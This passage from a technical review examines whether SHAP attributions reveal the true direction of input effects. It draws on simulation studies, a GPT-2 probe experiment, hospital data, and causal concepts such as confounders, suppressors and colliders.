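|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant output | 100% | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Airfoil noise | 100% | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| Concrete strength | 98% | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| California housing | 88% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Energy efficiency | 88% | 0.93 | 0.89 |
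| Air quality | 81% | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Bike sharing | 64% | 0.40 | 0.89 |

For the power plant, one sign per input is probably an adequate summary, because a straight-line model reproduces nearly everything the random forest does. The airfoil result needs more care because the regression misses more than a third of the variation in the output, even though every input has a clear direction. "Clear" means only that the slope's confidence interval excludes zero. In the earlier case where 10% of rows respond the opposite way, a large sample would give a slope close to +0.8 with a very narrow interval, which would not reveal that minority.

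Keeping only the top inputs can also reverse the sign of a coefficient. Suppose a linear model has a weight of +0.5 on one standardised input and −0.4 on each of three others, each of which has a correlation of 0.8 with the first. The first input has the largest mean absolute interventional SHAP value. If the table keeps only that input, its coefficient before rescaling is 0.5 − 3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = −0.46, because it also picks up the effects of the three omitted inputs. If those three are related to each other only through the first, fidelity would be about 0.55, which is close to the value for concrete and would not suggest a problem. The rank correlation between the first input and its interventional SHAP values would be +1, which is the right direction. Including all the inputs would fix the regression, but the table would be longer and the coefficients less certain.

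### Comparing pairs of houses

Xu and colleagues' pairwise Shapley values compare a house with one other real house instead of an average background. An example from their model of house prices in King County, Washington, compares a home with a similar one that is 430 square feet larger and on a street two levels noisier. The home's smaller size lowers its predicted price by $27,000, and its quieter street raises it by $38,000. Dividing each attribution by the difference in the input gives an amount per unit, and the sign of that amount is the direction.

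For ordinary SHAP values, they calculated a comparable amount by dividing the difference between two houses' SHAP values by the difference in their floor areas. Across 500 pairs, the amounts per square foot were as follows.

| Method | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline of zeros | $95 | $250 |
| TreeSHAP | $158 | $235 |
| Interventional SHAP | $172 | $239 |
| Conditional SHAP | $234 | $244 |
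| Pairwise, random house | $191 | $135 |
| Pairwise, comparable house | $189 | $139 |

All the averages are positive, but the spread is much wider for the ordinary methods. Xu and colleagues then counted how often the amount had the expected sign: positive for floor area and building grade, and negative for traffic noise. If two houses had the same value for an input, the correct amount was zero. The pairwise methods were correct most often for all three inputs.

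The test's design favours pairwise values. In a monotone model, the sign guarantee covers pairwise values, because they have a single baseline, but not the difference between the SHAP values of two houses that also differ in other ways. When two houses have the same value for an input, its pairwise value is also automatically zero, so part of the score was certain in advance.

The expected signs were also the researchers' beliefs about house prices, not measurements of the model. If the model predicted lower prices for some houses when their floor area increased, a faithful explanation would score worse for showing it. A fairer test would change one input at a time and compare the attribution with the change in the prediction. Xu and colleagues ran such a test, altering the floor area of 500 houses by up to 250 square feet. The pairwise value matched the change in predicted price every time,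 but this was guaranteed because the two are equal by construction when only one input differs.

Randomly chosen comparison houses gave almost the same average and spread as carefully matched ones, which suggests that most of the improvement comes from using a single baseline. However, for several inputs that should raise the price, the direction was more consistent when the two houses being compared were more alike.

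### A test inside GPT-2 Small

The October 2026 study *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* compared averaged SHAP values with the measured effects of changing an input. The inputs were sparse autoencoder features, the patterns of internal activity mentioned earlier, from the language model GPT-2 Small. The researchers trained a logistic regression probe to tell from these features whether a film review was positive or negative, and it was right 76% of the time. They then applied SHAP to the probe, with 100 reviews as the background, and averaged each feature's signed values over 2,000 other reviews.

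To measure the real effects, they increased one feature at a time at the last word of the text and recorded how far this shifted the language model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The table shows the rank correlations with the measured effects across 116 features.

| Summary | Size of the effect | Direction of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged SHAP value | 0.256 | −0.054 |
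| Probe weight | 0.096 | 0.410 |

Averaged SHAP values gave some indication of which features had large effects, but not of the direction of those effects. Because the probe is linear, each averaged value is the probe weight times the difference between the feature's mean in the 2,000 reviews and its mean in the 100 background reviews. Both sets came from the same collection, so the sign of that difference was largely a matter of chance, and multiplying by it flipped the signs of some weights but not others.

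Scale may also explain part of the correlation with size, because the researchers increased features with higher typical activity by larger amounts, and those features tend to have larger SHAP values too.

As noted earlier, SHAP values for a single text match direction better than averaged ones. The researchers found this in a second part of the study, when they switched features off. These are the mean correlations among features active in the review, for the linear probe and for a second probe, a small neural network.

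| | SHAP for the same review | Averaged SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Direction, linear probe | +0.144 | −0.311 |
| Direction, neural probe | +0.094 | −0.438 |
| Size, linear probe | +0.202 | +0.285 |
| Size, neural probe | +0.077 | +0.371 |

For direction, the SHAP value from the same review did better than the averaged values in about nine reviews out of ten. Most features are zero most of the time, so an active feature in the linear probe is usually above its background average, and its SHAP value then has the same sign as its weight. Even so, a correlation of 0.144 is weak. For size, the averaged values did better with the neural probe, but the difference for the linear probe could have been chance.

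The negative correlations for averaged SHAP are worse than guessing. This may be because a few unusually high values among only 100 background reviews can push a rarely active feature's background mean far too high. The gap is then negative, and the feature's averaged SHAP value has the opposite sign to its weight. The comparison included the features with the largest averaged values, so it would have picked up many such cases.

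The study covers one task and a language model with 124 million parameters, far smaller than current ones. Its measure of the real effect was also noisy. Deleting the only emotional word from a review moved the preference for "wonderful" in the expected direction in just 77% of cases.

SHAP also explained the probe, whereas the steering effects came from the language model, so even a perfect explanation of the probe could have failed this test. But the same mismatch applies to the probe weights, which reached 0.410, so it can't be the main reason averaged SHAP values did so much worse on direction.

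## Simulation tests of whether SHAP recovers direction in data

The GPT-2 experiment compared attributions with a model's behaviour. Many researchers instead report SHAP directions as findings about customers, patients or firms. Testing this use requires knowing the true directions in advance, which researchers almost never do with real data. They therefore simulate data using a rule that turns inputs into outcomes, called a data-generating process. They then fit a model to the simulated data alone and compare its SHAP values with the rule.

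### What business researchers conclude from SHAP

Wang and colleagues ran simulations on 81 datasets to test whether SHAP recovers the direction of an input's effect in the data. The test matters because researchers read directions from attributions in 75.4% of the 181 business papers the team reviewed, and made claims about the data in 42.5% (77 papers).

A direction read from SHAP may well be correct as a statement about the model. But some of the wording Wang and colleagues collected is clearly wrong. One example recommends options with a positive mean SHAP value because they supposedly have positive effects, even though the sign of that mean depends largely on which rows the analyst averages.

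Wang and colleagues' percentages describe the papers they found, not a random sample of the field. They screened search results until they had 150 papers that actually used SHAP or LIME, then added papers from leading journals. They labelled the papers themselves, had GPT-5.2 label them too, and rechecked the disagreements, with people making the final decisions. To count as misuse, a paper had to get a severity score of 4 from GPT-5.2, but the scale in the published prompt stops at 3, so the exact rule for the automatic labels is unclear.

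### How direction alignment works

Wang and colleagues call their measure of correct directions direction alignment. For one input in one test row, the calculation has four steps:

1. Compute the input's SHAP value.
2. Move the input up or down by one, two or three standard deviations, leave the other inputs alone, and compute its SHAP value again.
3. Apply the true rule to both versions of the row, and note whether the outcome rises or falls.
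4. Count the move as correct if the SHAP value and the true outcome changed in the same direction.

The score is the share of correct moves. Wang and colleagues average it over 100 test rows and the five most important inputs.

For example, suppose the true score is x − 0.4x², with x measured in standard deviations. The fitted model has missed the curve and predicts a score of x. For a row at x = 0, the six moves give these results:

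| Move | Change in true score | Change in SHAP value | Same direction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −6.6 | −3 | yes |
| −2 | −3.6 | −2 | yes |
| −1 | −1.4 | −1 | yes |
| +1 | +0.6 | +1 | yes |
| +2 | +0.4 | +2 | yes |
| +3 | −0.6 | +3 | no |

Direction alignment is 5/6, or 0.83. The SHAP values describe the model perfectly here, and the one error comes from the model. In other cases the model is right and the SHAP trend is wrong. The score doesn't show which kind of error occurred.

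In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) distinguish being true to the data-generating process from being true to the model, and test explanations only against the model. In their test on tabular data, they trained a neural network on a rule with three inputs. They then lowered each input by a hundredth of its range and took the change in the network's output as that input's true importance. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the true importance, the gradient scored 0.98, Integrated Gradients 0.64 and KernelSHAP 0.60.

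The gradient was certain to score best, because the test measured the change over a tiny step, which is almost the same as a slope. KernelSHAP used a baseline of zeros, so it measured the effect of moving an input all the way from zero to its actual value. Each input entered the rule through a sine curve that flattens near the top of its range, where a small step changes little but the total rise from zero is largest. The test also used the gradient's absolute value, which has no direction.

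### Testing the sign of a single value

Direction alignment tests the SHAP trend because it compares two SHAP values for the same input. In the first version of their study, Wang and colleagues instead compared the sign of each individual SHAP value with the sign of the true coefficient.

That version used 100 datasets with 3 to 100 independent inputs, linear rules and no noise. The fitted models predicted 82% to 99% of test cases correctly. But with more than 20 inputs, on average fewer than half of the SHAP signs were correct. Wang and colleagues called this "worse than random guessing" and alarming.

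The formula for linear models predicts this result of about one half, however good the model is, because half the rows of a symmetrical input lie below its average. The scoring can push the result slightly below one half, because it counted an input with a true coefficient of zero as correct only if its SHAP value was tiny compared with the largest one in the row.

Wang and colleagues derived the same formula and proposed dividing each SHAP value by the input's distance from its average as a remedy, which returns the coefficient in a linear model. They tested this on a neural network fitted to 5,000 simulated loan applications with ten inputs. The rank correlation between the SHAP and true rankings rose from near 0 to about 0.6. Many signs also improved, but those for being married and having a cosigner got worse.

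One of their simulated applicants shows a different kind of error. He was married, which slightly raises the chance of approval under the true rule, but his SHAP value for marriage was negative. The network must have lowered its prediction for married people in at least some combinations of the other inputs, because "married" is the higher of the two possible values and so can't be below average. The true effect was small, with a coefficient of 0.1 compared with 5 for the credit score, so the network could get its direction wrong and still predict well.

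### The 81 datasets

For the current version, Wang and colleagues varied four properties of the data and gave each of them three levels, which makes 81 combinations:

| Property | Levels |
|---|---|
| Number of inputs | 10, 20, 30 |
| Strength of the correlation | 0, 0.5, 1 |
| Squared terms in the rule | 0, 5, 10 |
| Interactions in the rule | 0, 5, 10 |

Each dataset had 5,000 rows and a yes-or-no outcome. The inputs were normally distributed, and the coefficients were random numbers between −1 and 1. Wang and colleagues tried nine algorithms on every dataset, including three kinds of boosted trees, with about 81 settings per algorithm, and explained the most accurate model. The SHAP explanations took almost 28 days on a server with 80 processor cores, compared with about an hour for LIME, so they explained only 100 rows per model.

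The directions were good on average. LIME's direction alignment averaged at least 0.9 for all but the largest moves, and SHAP did better. This comparison is a little uncertain, because the main text gives a step of 0.1 for LIME while the appendix describes steps of one to three standard deviations. But the scores had a long lower tail, so in some datasets many directions were wrong even though the model predicted well. A researcher with one real dataset has no true rule to compare with, so they can't tell whether their dataset is in that tail.

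Wang and colleagues also scored strength alignment, which measures how well the ranking of inputs by size of attribution matches their ranking by true importance. Where SHAP did badly, it scored lower on strength alignment than on direction.

Raising the number of background rows from 500 to 2,000 had no significant effect on either of SHAP's scores, and its direction alignment was about the same whether the moves were one, two or three standard deviations.

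More surprisingly, squared terms and interactions hardly mattered either. The SHAP trend includes half of each interaction, so it has the wrong sign only when the interaction opposes the input's own effect and is between one and two times as large. By a rough calculation, this happens in about 8% of rows for an input with one interaction and never for an input with none. The calculation draws coefficients as in these simulations and assumes a perfect model explained in log-odds. A rule with a few very strong interactions would cause more wrong signs.

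### Accuracy

To see how accuracy affects alignment scores, Wang and colleagues trained 12 boosted-tree models on each dataset, three in each of four accuracy bands between 70% and 90%. Alignment rose by 0.104 for every 5 percentage points of accuracy. At that rate, a model in the top band scores about 0.3 higher than one in the bottom band.

The study concludes that high accuracy is necessary for correct explanations but doesn't guarantee them. The second claim is well supported, because in the first version of the study, even the explanations of a network with an AUC of 0.99 gave some inputs the wrong direction.

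The first half depends on the simulations having little noise. In a typical dataset with ten inputs and a linear rule, a model that matched the rule exactly would be right about 98% of the time, so a model that is right 75% of the time has missed much of the rule. Real outcomes are often much noisier. If the noise varies as much as the true score does, even the true rule predicts only 75% of yes-or-no outcomes correctly, even though all its directions are right. The figure of 0.104 therefore doesn't carry over to a hospital or a bank, where nobody knows how accurate the best possible model would be.

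### Correlated inputs

Correlation between inputs was the main cause of error, even though each dataset had at most one correlated pair among its 10 to 30 inputs. Part of the reason is that Wang and colleagues created the pair by replacing one input with a mixture of another input and random noise. At a strength of 1, the mixture contains no noise, so in 27 of the 81 datasets one input is an exact copy of another.

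The copy still has its own coefficient in the true rule. Suppose the original has a coefficient of +0.8 and the copy has −0.3. Because the two columns always move together, the data show only that raising both by one unit adds 0.5 to the score. A model that gives each column a coefficient of +0.25 therefore predicts every row perfectly. When the tester raises only the copy, the true score falls but the copy's SHAP value rises, which counts as an error.

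No method could have avoided this error, because the two columns never move separately in the data. With random coefficients, the two true directions are opposite in about half of such datasets. At a strength of 0.5, 5,000 rows are plenty to tell the inputs apart. The study tested no strengths in between, such as 0.8 or 0.9, where an analyst would most want to know how quickly the directions become unreliable.

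In a milder case from the first version of the study, married applicants in the simulated loan data were more likely to have a cosigner. SHAP almost never gave the correct sign for marriage, even after Wang and colleagues divided its values by the input's distance from the average. When they made the two inputs independent, the sign was right much more often. But the fitted network may also have changed, so the error isn't necessarily due to the way correlation changes SHAP values.

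### Equally accurate models that disagree

The duplicated column is an extreme case of the Rashomon effect, Leo Breiman's 2001 term for the fact that many models can predict equally well while using the inputs differently. A Rashomon set contains all the models whose performance is within a small margin of the best.

For the two columns above, the coefficient pairs (0.8, −0.3), (0.25, 0.25), (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) give the same predictions for every row. SHAP would describe each model correctly, but its trend for the second column would be down, up, flat and up, respectively. The algorithm and its settings determine which trend the analyst reports.

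Wang and colleagues asked whether such disagreement could serve as a warning. For each dataset, they kept ten highly accurate models and measured how similar the models' attributions were. This similarity had a correlation of 0.792 with strength alignment, so it is a useful guide to whether a ranking of inputs is right. Its correlation with SHAP's direction alignment was only 0.326, which leaves about nine-tenths of the variation in direction alignment between datasets unexplained.

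For SHAP's directions, agreement in explanations was not more informative than agreement in predictions, contrary to the paper's claim. Agreement in explanations had a correlation of 0.326, and agreement in predictions had one of 0.344. With 81 datasets, that gap could easily be chance, and neither correlation is high enough to confirm that a direction is correct.

Agreement among models doesn't prove that a direction is correct, because accurate models can share a mistake. Several of the nine algorithms build boosted trees in similar ways. If all ten models split the effect of the duplicated columns evenly, they agree completely but all give the wrong direction for the copy.

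Averaging the attributions of the ten models doesn't help SHAP with direction either. According to the study's appendix, which describes the significance tests, averaging significantly lowered SHAP's direction alignment compared with the single most accurate model, and only LIME's rankings improved significantly. This conflicts with the main text, according to which averaging improved SHAP. In the first version, averaging over ten neural networks made no significant difference to SHAP but improved LIME in both direction and ranking.

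Choosing a simpler model looked more promising in that version. On the loan data, a network with two hidden units had an AUC of about 0.98, nearly the same as the 0.99 of a network with 100. With the smaller network, SHAP gave the correct sign significantly more often for age and credit history, and its lists of the most important inputs also improved. However, the test used only one dataset, and its linear rule suits a simple model.

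### The sign of an interaction

An earlier simulation from epidemiology was more favourable to SHAP. Orsini, Moore and Wolk (2022), in *Interaction Analysis Based on Shapley Values and Extreme Gradient Boosting*, tested whether SHAP would show that a healthy diet lowers mortality more for women than for men. They based their simulations on data from 47,770 Swedish adults and generated 1,000 datasets of that size for each of three scenarios.

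The scenarios differ in the odds ratio, which is the odds of dying with a healthy diet divided by the odds without one. The SHAP odds ratio, calculated separately for men and women, starts from the average SHAP value of diet among people with a healthy diet minus the average among people without one. This difference is then converted from log-odds to an odds ratio. The result is a SHAP trend for an input with two values.

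| True odds ratio (men, women) | SHAP finds the right sign | Logistic regression finds the right sign | Logistic regression detects the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75, 0.70 | 86% | 93% | 28% |
| 0.75, 0.65 | 99% | 100% | 83% |
| 0.75, 0.60 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

SHAP did nearly as well as the regression, even though the regression included a term for this interaction and the boosted trees had to learn it from the data. The last column is the share of datasets in which a significance test on the regression rejected the hypothesis of no interaction. Orsini and colleagues conclude that SHAP is also better at detecting larger interactions, but they ran no such test on the SHAP values.

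They noticed that SHAP tended to understate the difference between the sexes, which happens because SHAP gives the input only half of its interaction with sex. In the third scenario, even with a perfect model, SHAP would give odds ratios of about 0.71 for men and 0.64 for women, instead of 0.75 and 0.60. The same thing happened with the real Swedish data. Logistic regression estimated odds ratios of 0.75 and 0.70. Giving the input half of the interaction would change these to 0.74 and 0.71, and SHAP gave 0.74 and 0.72.

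The task was easy in several ways. The sample was large, both inputs had only two values, a healthy diet lowered mortality for both sexes, and the researchers knew which pair of inputs to examine.

Finding the right inputs is much harder. *Provable Recovery of Locally Important Signed Features and Interactions from Random Forest* (2025) tested whether a method's ten highest-ranked interactions for a given row include all the true ones. In one group of simulations with 1,000 rows, TreeSHAP succeeded in 0% to 15% of runs, depending on the type of interaction and the amount of noise, while two other measures succeeded almost every time. SHAP can therefore be a poor tool for discovering interactions even when it gives the correct sign for those an analyst already suspects.

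### Simulated data and real data

The data in all these simulations are tidier than real data. In the 81 datasets, the inputs follow bell curves, no values are missing, and at most two inputs are related. A hospital table may have dozens of related measurements, skewed counts, rare conditions, and missing values that depend on how ill the patient is. The score also covers only the five most important inputs, so the results give little evidence about the weaker effects that researchers often want to report.

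The models in these simulations are also given every input that affects the outcome. In real data, an unrecorded cause can influence both an input and the outcome, so even a perfectly accurate model may have the wrong direction for the real effect. A simulation without hidden causes can't measure how often this happens, so a high score on it is closer to an upper limit on SHAP's accuracy in real studies than to a forecast of it.

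In the first version of their study, Wang and colleagues used real mortgage applications from Boston. The true effects were unknown, so they used the coefficients of a published logistic regression in their place. Dividing the SHAP values by the input's distance from its average, together with choosing a simpler network, significantly improved agreement with the signs of those coefficients for all but two inputs. If the regression left out an important input, however, its coefficients and the adjusted SHAP values could be wrong in the same way.

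Another substitute is to compare two models of the same real data. Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023) did this with data from two Australian hospitals in *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*. One set of models predicted whether a ward patient would trigger an alarm within eight hours, and the other whether a child would return to hospital within 30 days. The researchers measured how often the SHAP values from boosted trees and from a neural network had the same sign for patients whose outcome the models predicted correctly.

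| Prediction | Leading input | Top five inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm within eight hours | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Return within 30 days | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.41 |

The sign of the largest attribution hardly depended on the type of model, but agreement over all inputs was close to chance. A small difference between two models can change the sign of an attribution near zero. The agreement of 0.41 may be below one half because boosted trees ignore some inputs entirely, giving them a SHAP value of exactly zero, which matches neither sign.

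The hospital's system also logged which vital sign had set off each alarm, which allowed a rare check of SHAP against a recorded fact. SHAP's leading input matched the logged vital sign in 48% of cases for the boosted trees and 69% for the neural network. These rates rose to between 75% and 80% when Brankovic and colleagues left out patients whose leading input was administrative, such as length of stay. They checked only whether SHAP picked the right vital sign, not whether it gave the right direction for its effect.

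## Why the model's direction can differ from the real effect

Even if a model predicts well and SHAP correctly shows the direction of its response to every input, that direction can differ from the input's real effect. A predictive model only has to learn which inputs are associated with the outcome, and an input can be associated with the outcome without affecting it. A causal diagram shows which variables affect which, using arrows from causes to effects.

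### Confounding

A confounder is a common cause of an input and the outcome. For the discounts a company offers to its subscribers, the diagram might be

discount ← need for the product → renewal

Sales staff offer larger discounts to customers who seem to need the product less, and those customers are less likely to renew. Customers with larger discounts therefore cancel more often, even if the discounts never cause anyone to cancel.

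*Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in SHAP's own documentation, simulates 10,000 customers of such a company. Dillon, LaRiviere, Lundberg and colleagues gave a boosted-tree model eight inputs but withheld two variables, each customer's need for the product and the number of bugs they ran into. Because they wrote the simulation, they knew the true effects and could compare the SHAP trends with them.

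| Input | SHAP trend | True effect on renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | up | none |
| Discount | down | small increase |
| Ad spend | up | none |
| Sales calls | up, but too shallow | increase |
| State of the economy | up | increase |

The trend for bugs reported is positive because customers who need the product use it more, so they run into and report more bugs. But running into a bug makes renewal slightly less likely.

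A rough calculation from the simulation's code suggests that the confounding is more than 20 times as large as the discount's real effect. An extra 10 percentage points of discount raises the log-odds of renewal by 0.035. But customers who get 10 points more also have, on average, a need about 0.65 standard deviations lower, which reduces the log-odds by about 0.8.

Ad spend is different because the model had both of its confounders as inputs. Heavy product use and a recent upgrade both raise renewal, and the company spends more on ads for customers with either one. The model could have ignored ad spend, but boosting favours simple models, and ad spend combines the two real causes in one number.

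Double machine learning can remove the influence of measured confounders. The analyst trains one model to predict ad spend from the other inputs, and another to predict renewal from those same inputs, then tests whether the first model's errors help to predict the second model's errors. On the simulated customers, this method correctly found no evidence that ad spend affects renewal (P = 0.85).

For the discount, the same method gave a large negative effect. The table has no column for need, so the leftover variation in discounts still partly reflects it. Dillon and colleagues also expect the method to fail for bugs reported, because need is a hidden cause there too. To get these directions right, the company would have to measure need, run an experiment with random discounts, or find something close to an experiment. For example, if only customers above a fixed monthly revenue qualify for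 a discount, the company could compare those just above the cut-off with those just below it.

The model showed the right direction for the economy because the economy was independent of all the other causes of renewal. The trend for sales calls was too shallow because calls affect renewal partly by leading to further interactions with customers, and the model attributed most of the calls' effect to those interactions. A model fitted to sales calls alone came closer to the true effect.

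Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, built a medical example, in which a boosted-tree model predicts kidney disease in 20,000 simulated hospital patients. One part of their diagram is

insulin prescription ← diabetes → kidney disease

In a model without diabetes as an input, insulin was the input most strongly associated with kidney disease. Taking patients off insulin would not protect their kidneys and would probably make them sicker. Smoking, a real cause of kidney disease, mattered least to the predictions because it acts through high blood pressure, which was already an input. The model was still well calibrated and had an AUC of 0.80 on new patients.

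### Suppressors

A suppressor is an input that improves predictions only by cancelling noise in another input. Suppose a clinic weighs patients with their clothes on and wants to know their body weight. The diagram is

body weight → scale reading ← weight of clothes

Suppose a model predicts a patient's body weight from a scale reading and the weight of the patient's clothes. The best prediction is the scale reading minus the weight of the clothes, so the weight of the clothes gets a coefficient of −1. If clothes weigh 2 kg on average, a patient wearing 5 kg of clothes gets a SHAP value of −3 for them. This describes the model correctly, but wearing heavier clothes doesn't reduce body weight.

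*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) gives the general form. Let s be a signal and n independent noise, with constants a, b and c that are not zero:

x₁ = a·s + b·n  
x₂ = c·n  
y = s

A linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ predicts y perfectly if it equals s whatever the noise is. Substituting the first two lines gives

w₁a·s + (w₁b + w₂c)·n = s

The coefficient of s must be 1, so w₁ = 1/a. The coefficient of n must be 0, so w₂ = −b/(ac). If all three constants are positive, x₂ gets a negative weight even though it is unrelated to y.

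An input that does have its own association with the outcome can also get a coefficient with the opposite sign. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) gives the formula for a regression with two standardised inputs. The coefficient of the input with the weaker correlation is

(r_weak − r_strong × r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

where r_weak and r_strong are the correlations of the two inputs with the outcome, and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. Suppose these are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3. The weaker input goes with higher outcomes, but its coefficient is (0.1 − 0.15)/0.91, or about −0.05. The usual check for correlated inputs, the variance inflation factor, would be only 1.10 here, far too low to raise concern. The linguistic study had the same value in an analysis at risk of this reversal.

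In *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (2025), Clark, Wilming and colleagues looked for such inputs in MIMIC-IV, a large collection of hospital records, using additive models that predict whether a patient dies. They found examples of three kinds.

| Kind of input | Own association with mortality | Role in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Classical suppressor | none | used |
| Negative suppressor | some | used in the opposite direction |
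| Indirect cause | predictive | not used |

SHAP trends would reproduce these roles because the models are additive. A doctor reading the plot for the negative suppressor would therefore get the direction of the association backwards.

The proposed corrections replace the model's weights with each input's own association. For linear models, *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) describes using the covariance between each input and the model's output. In the clothes example, the output is body weight, which doesn't vary with clothes, so clothes get a value of zero. Clark and colleagues extend the idea to additive models with PatternGAM, which uses the model's curve for one input as the only input in a new logistic regression. A coefficient near zero flattens the curve, and a negative one flips it.

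PatternGAM works for showing which inputs go with the outcome, but it can turn a correct answer about the real effect into a wrong one. In the earlier example of debt and income, debt had a coefficient of +0.5 in the lender's risk score, but people with more debt had lower scores on average because they also earned more. If income leads people to borrow and also protects them from default, income is a confounder, and +0.5 may well be the real effect. PatternGAM would reverse its sign. When an input's direction in the model is the opposite of its association with the outcome, only the causal diagram can show which direction matches the real effect.

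### Colliders

The scale reading in the clothes example is a collider, a variable that two others influence. Among people with the same scale reading, those in heavier clothes weigh less, although clothes and body weight are unrelated in the whole group. Holding a collider fixed makes its causes look related, or changes a relation they already have. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) therefore treats suppression and collider bias as two aspects of the same phenomenon.

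Their main example is a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes, against the doctor's instructions:

carbohydrates at breakfast → blood glucose ← diabetes

The simulated glucose reading is

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + noise

where C is the carbohydrate intake, 60 on average, and Y is 1 for the 15% of patients with diabetes and 0 for the rest. The noise has a standard deviation of 10. Intake is unrelated to diabetes. For three patients with a glucose reading of 130, the formula gives these probabilities:

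| Carbohydrate intake | Probability of diabetes |
|---|---|
| 40 | 87% |
| 60 | 21% |
| 80 | 1% |

A blood sugar reading of 130 is normal after a large breakfast but suggests diabetes after a small one. In a model that has learned this, the SHAP values for carbohydrates will fall as carbohydrate intake rises, as if a large breakfast protected people from diabetes.

Martin and Haufe use conditional SHAP, but switching to the interventional form wouldn't help. At a fixed glucose reading, the model's log-odds of diabetes fall by 0.16 per unit of carbohydrate, so the interventional SHAP value for carbohydrate (C), in log-odds, is −0.16 × (C − 60).

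In this example, controlling for glucose creates a false effect, and leaving it out would have given the right answer of zero. The advice in SHAP's documentation doesn't account for this case. Dillon and colleagues suggest there that controlling for a variable is generally safer when analysts are unsure whether to, because leaving out a confounder creates false effects, while an unnecessary control tends to hide or split real ones.

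An analyst can hold a collider fixed without putting it in the model, simply through the choice of patients. In the simulation by Carriero and colleagues, age raises the risk of kidney disease, and both age and kidney disease put people in hospital:

age → hospital admission ← kidney disease

The model was trained only on data from hospital patients, and its SHAP values for age fell as age rose. Older people are often in hospital for other reasons, so a younger patient there is more likely to have kidney disease than an older one. This pattern holds among the hospital's patients and may help the model predict well there, but it's the opposite of age's real effect. Carriero and colleagues therefore warn against taking a surprising direction as a sign that a model works badly.

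*Neural Additive Models* (2020) reports a model of real intensive-care data in which patients with AIDS had a lower risk of dying, probably for a similar reason. Doctors thought this was probably correct, because AIDS is more treatable than other reasons for being in intensive care. The result doesn't mean that AIDS would lower anyone's risk of death.

### A correction that uses the causal diagram

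Martin and Haufe propose a modified Shapley value, which they name cc-Shapley, for "causal context". When conditional SHAP adds carbohydrates after glucose, it asks how much they improve the prediction for patients with the observed glucose reading. cc-Shapley asks the same question after an imagined intervention that sets glucose to that value. In the diagram, the intervention deletes every arrow into glucose, so the reading no longer carries information about breakfast or diabetes. For an input xᵢ joining a set S, the step becomes

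E[Y | xᵢ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

where E is the expected outcome and "do" marks the inputs that the intervention sets. The Shapley weights stay the same.

In the breakfast example, carbohydrates then get zero in both orders. Glucose keeps its positive value, which includes the extra precision gained from knowing what the patient ate. Martin and Haufe prove that an input always gets zero if the diagram has no open path from it to the outcome, whether through causes or through common causes.

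The method doesn't measure causal effects. It intervenes on the other inputs but only observes the one it explains, so that input can still be confounded. If the subscription company had measured need, the discount would still get a negative first step, because customers with large discounts renew less. Glucose also gets a positive value, although a high reading doesn't cause diabetes. Martin and Haufe intend this, because neither carbohydrates nor glucose would get any credit if the method intervened on every input. The new values also generally lack completeness.

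Above all, the analyst must already know the causal diagram and assume no hidden common causes. The analyst then estimates how each variable depends on its direct causes, simulates the interventions, and fits two models for every combination of an input and a set of other inputs. Without shortcuts, this quickly becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows.

Martin and Haufe tested the idea on 3,000 random linear systems with eight inputs each. They compared one input's coefficient on its own with its coefficient after adding a second input. When the second input acted mainly as a collider, adding its observed value often changed the coefficient substantially, whereas setting it by intervention left the coefficient almost unchanged. An algorithm inferred the causal diagrams from the data alone, but it requires linear relations and noise that isn't normally distributed, and the simulated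 data met both conditions.

In a second simulated test, each extra point of body mass index (BMI) raised the log-odds of diabetes by 0.1. BMI and diabetes both raised average blood sugar and the current glucose reading. But among people with a BMI of about 25 and the same average blood sugar, the simulation's formulas imply that the log-odds of diabetes fall by about 4.9 for each extra point of BMI. The ordinary Shapley values made a high BMI look protective. cc-Shapley showed the correct direction because it reduced to a simple comparison of diabetes rates at different BMIs, since neither blood measurement causes BMI or diabetes.

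That simple comparison isn't always enough, because an input can matter only in combination with another. Martin and Haufe illustrate this with the product of two coin flips. They code the flips as 0 and 1, but then each flip is informative about the product on its own. The example needs flips coded as −1 and +1.

The last test used real protein measurements and a causal diagram from earlier biological work to predict the level of one protein, PKA, from seven others. High levels of the protein PKC went with slightly higher PKA, but PKC's ordinary Shapley values showed a mixed or even opposite direction. cc-Shapley kept the slight positive direction. However, Martin and Haufe judged the result by how closely it matched each protein's individual association with PKA. Some of the data came from experiments in which biologists had altered individual proteins, so it might have been possible to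 compare the result with measured effects, which would have been a stronger test.

### Can an accurate model explain the phenomenon?

Scientists often explain a model to learn about what it predicts. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) argues that even a very accurate model and a very faithful explanation can't support a claim about how a phenomenon works. Accuracy is how well the model's predictions match outcomes, and faithfulness is how well the explanation matches the model, so neither shows whether the model works the way the phenomenon does.

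The first of three cases is a real study of neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The networks relied partly on the markers that label left and right on the image, because the positive and negative X-rays came from different sources. Swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

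In the second case, a false clue matches the outcome in all the data anyone can test. Suppose sick patients always lie differently on the X-ray table from healthy ones. A model that relies on posture and a model that relies on signs of disease then make the same predictions for every available patient, and researchers can't distinguish them by collecting more data of the same kind. They would need knowledge from outside the model to separate posture from disease, for example by editing disease into an image without changing the posture, or by finding a ward that positions every patient the same way.

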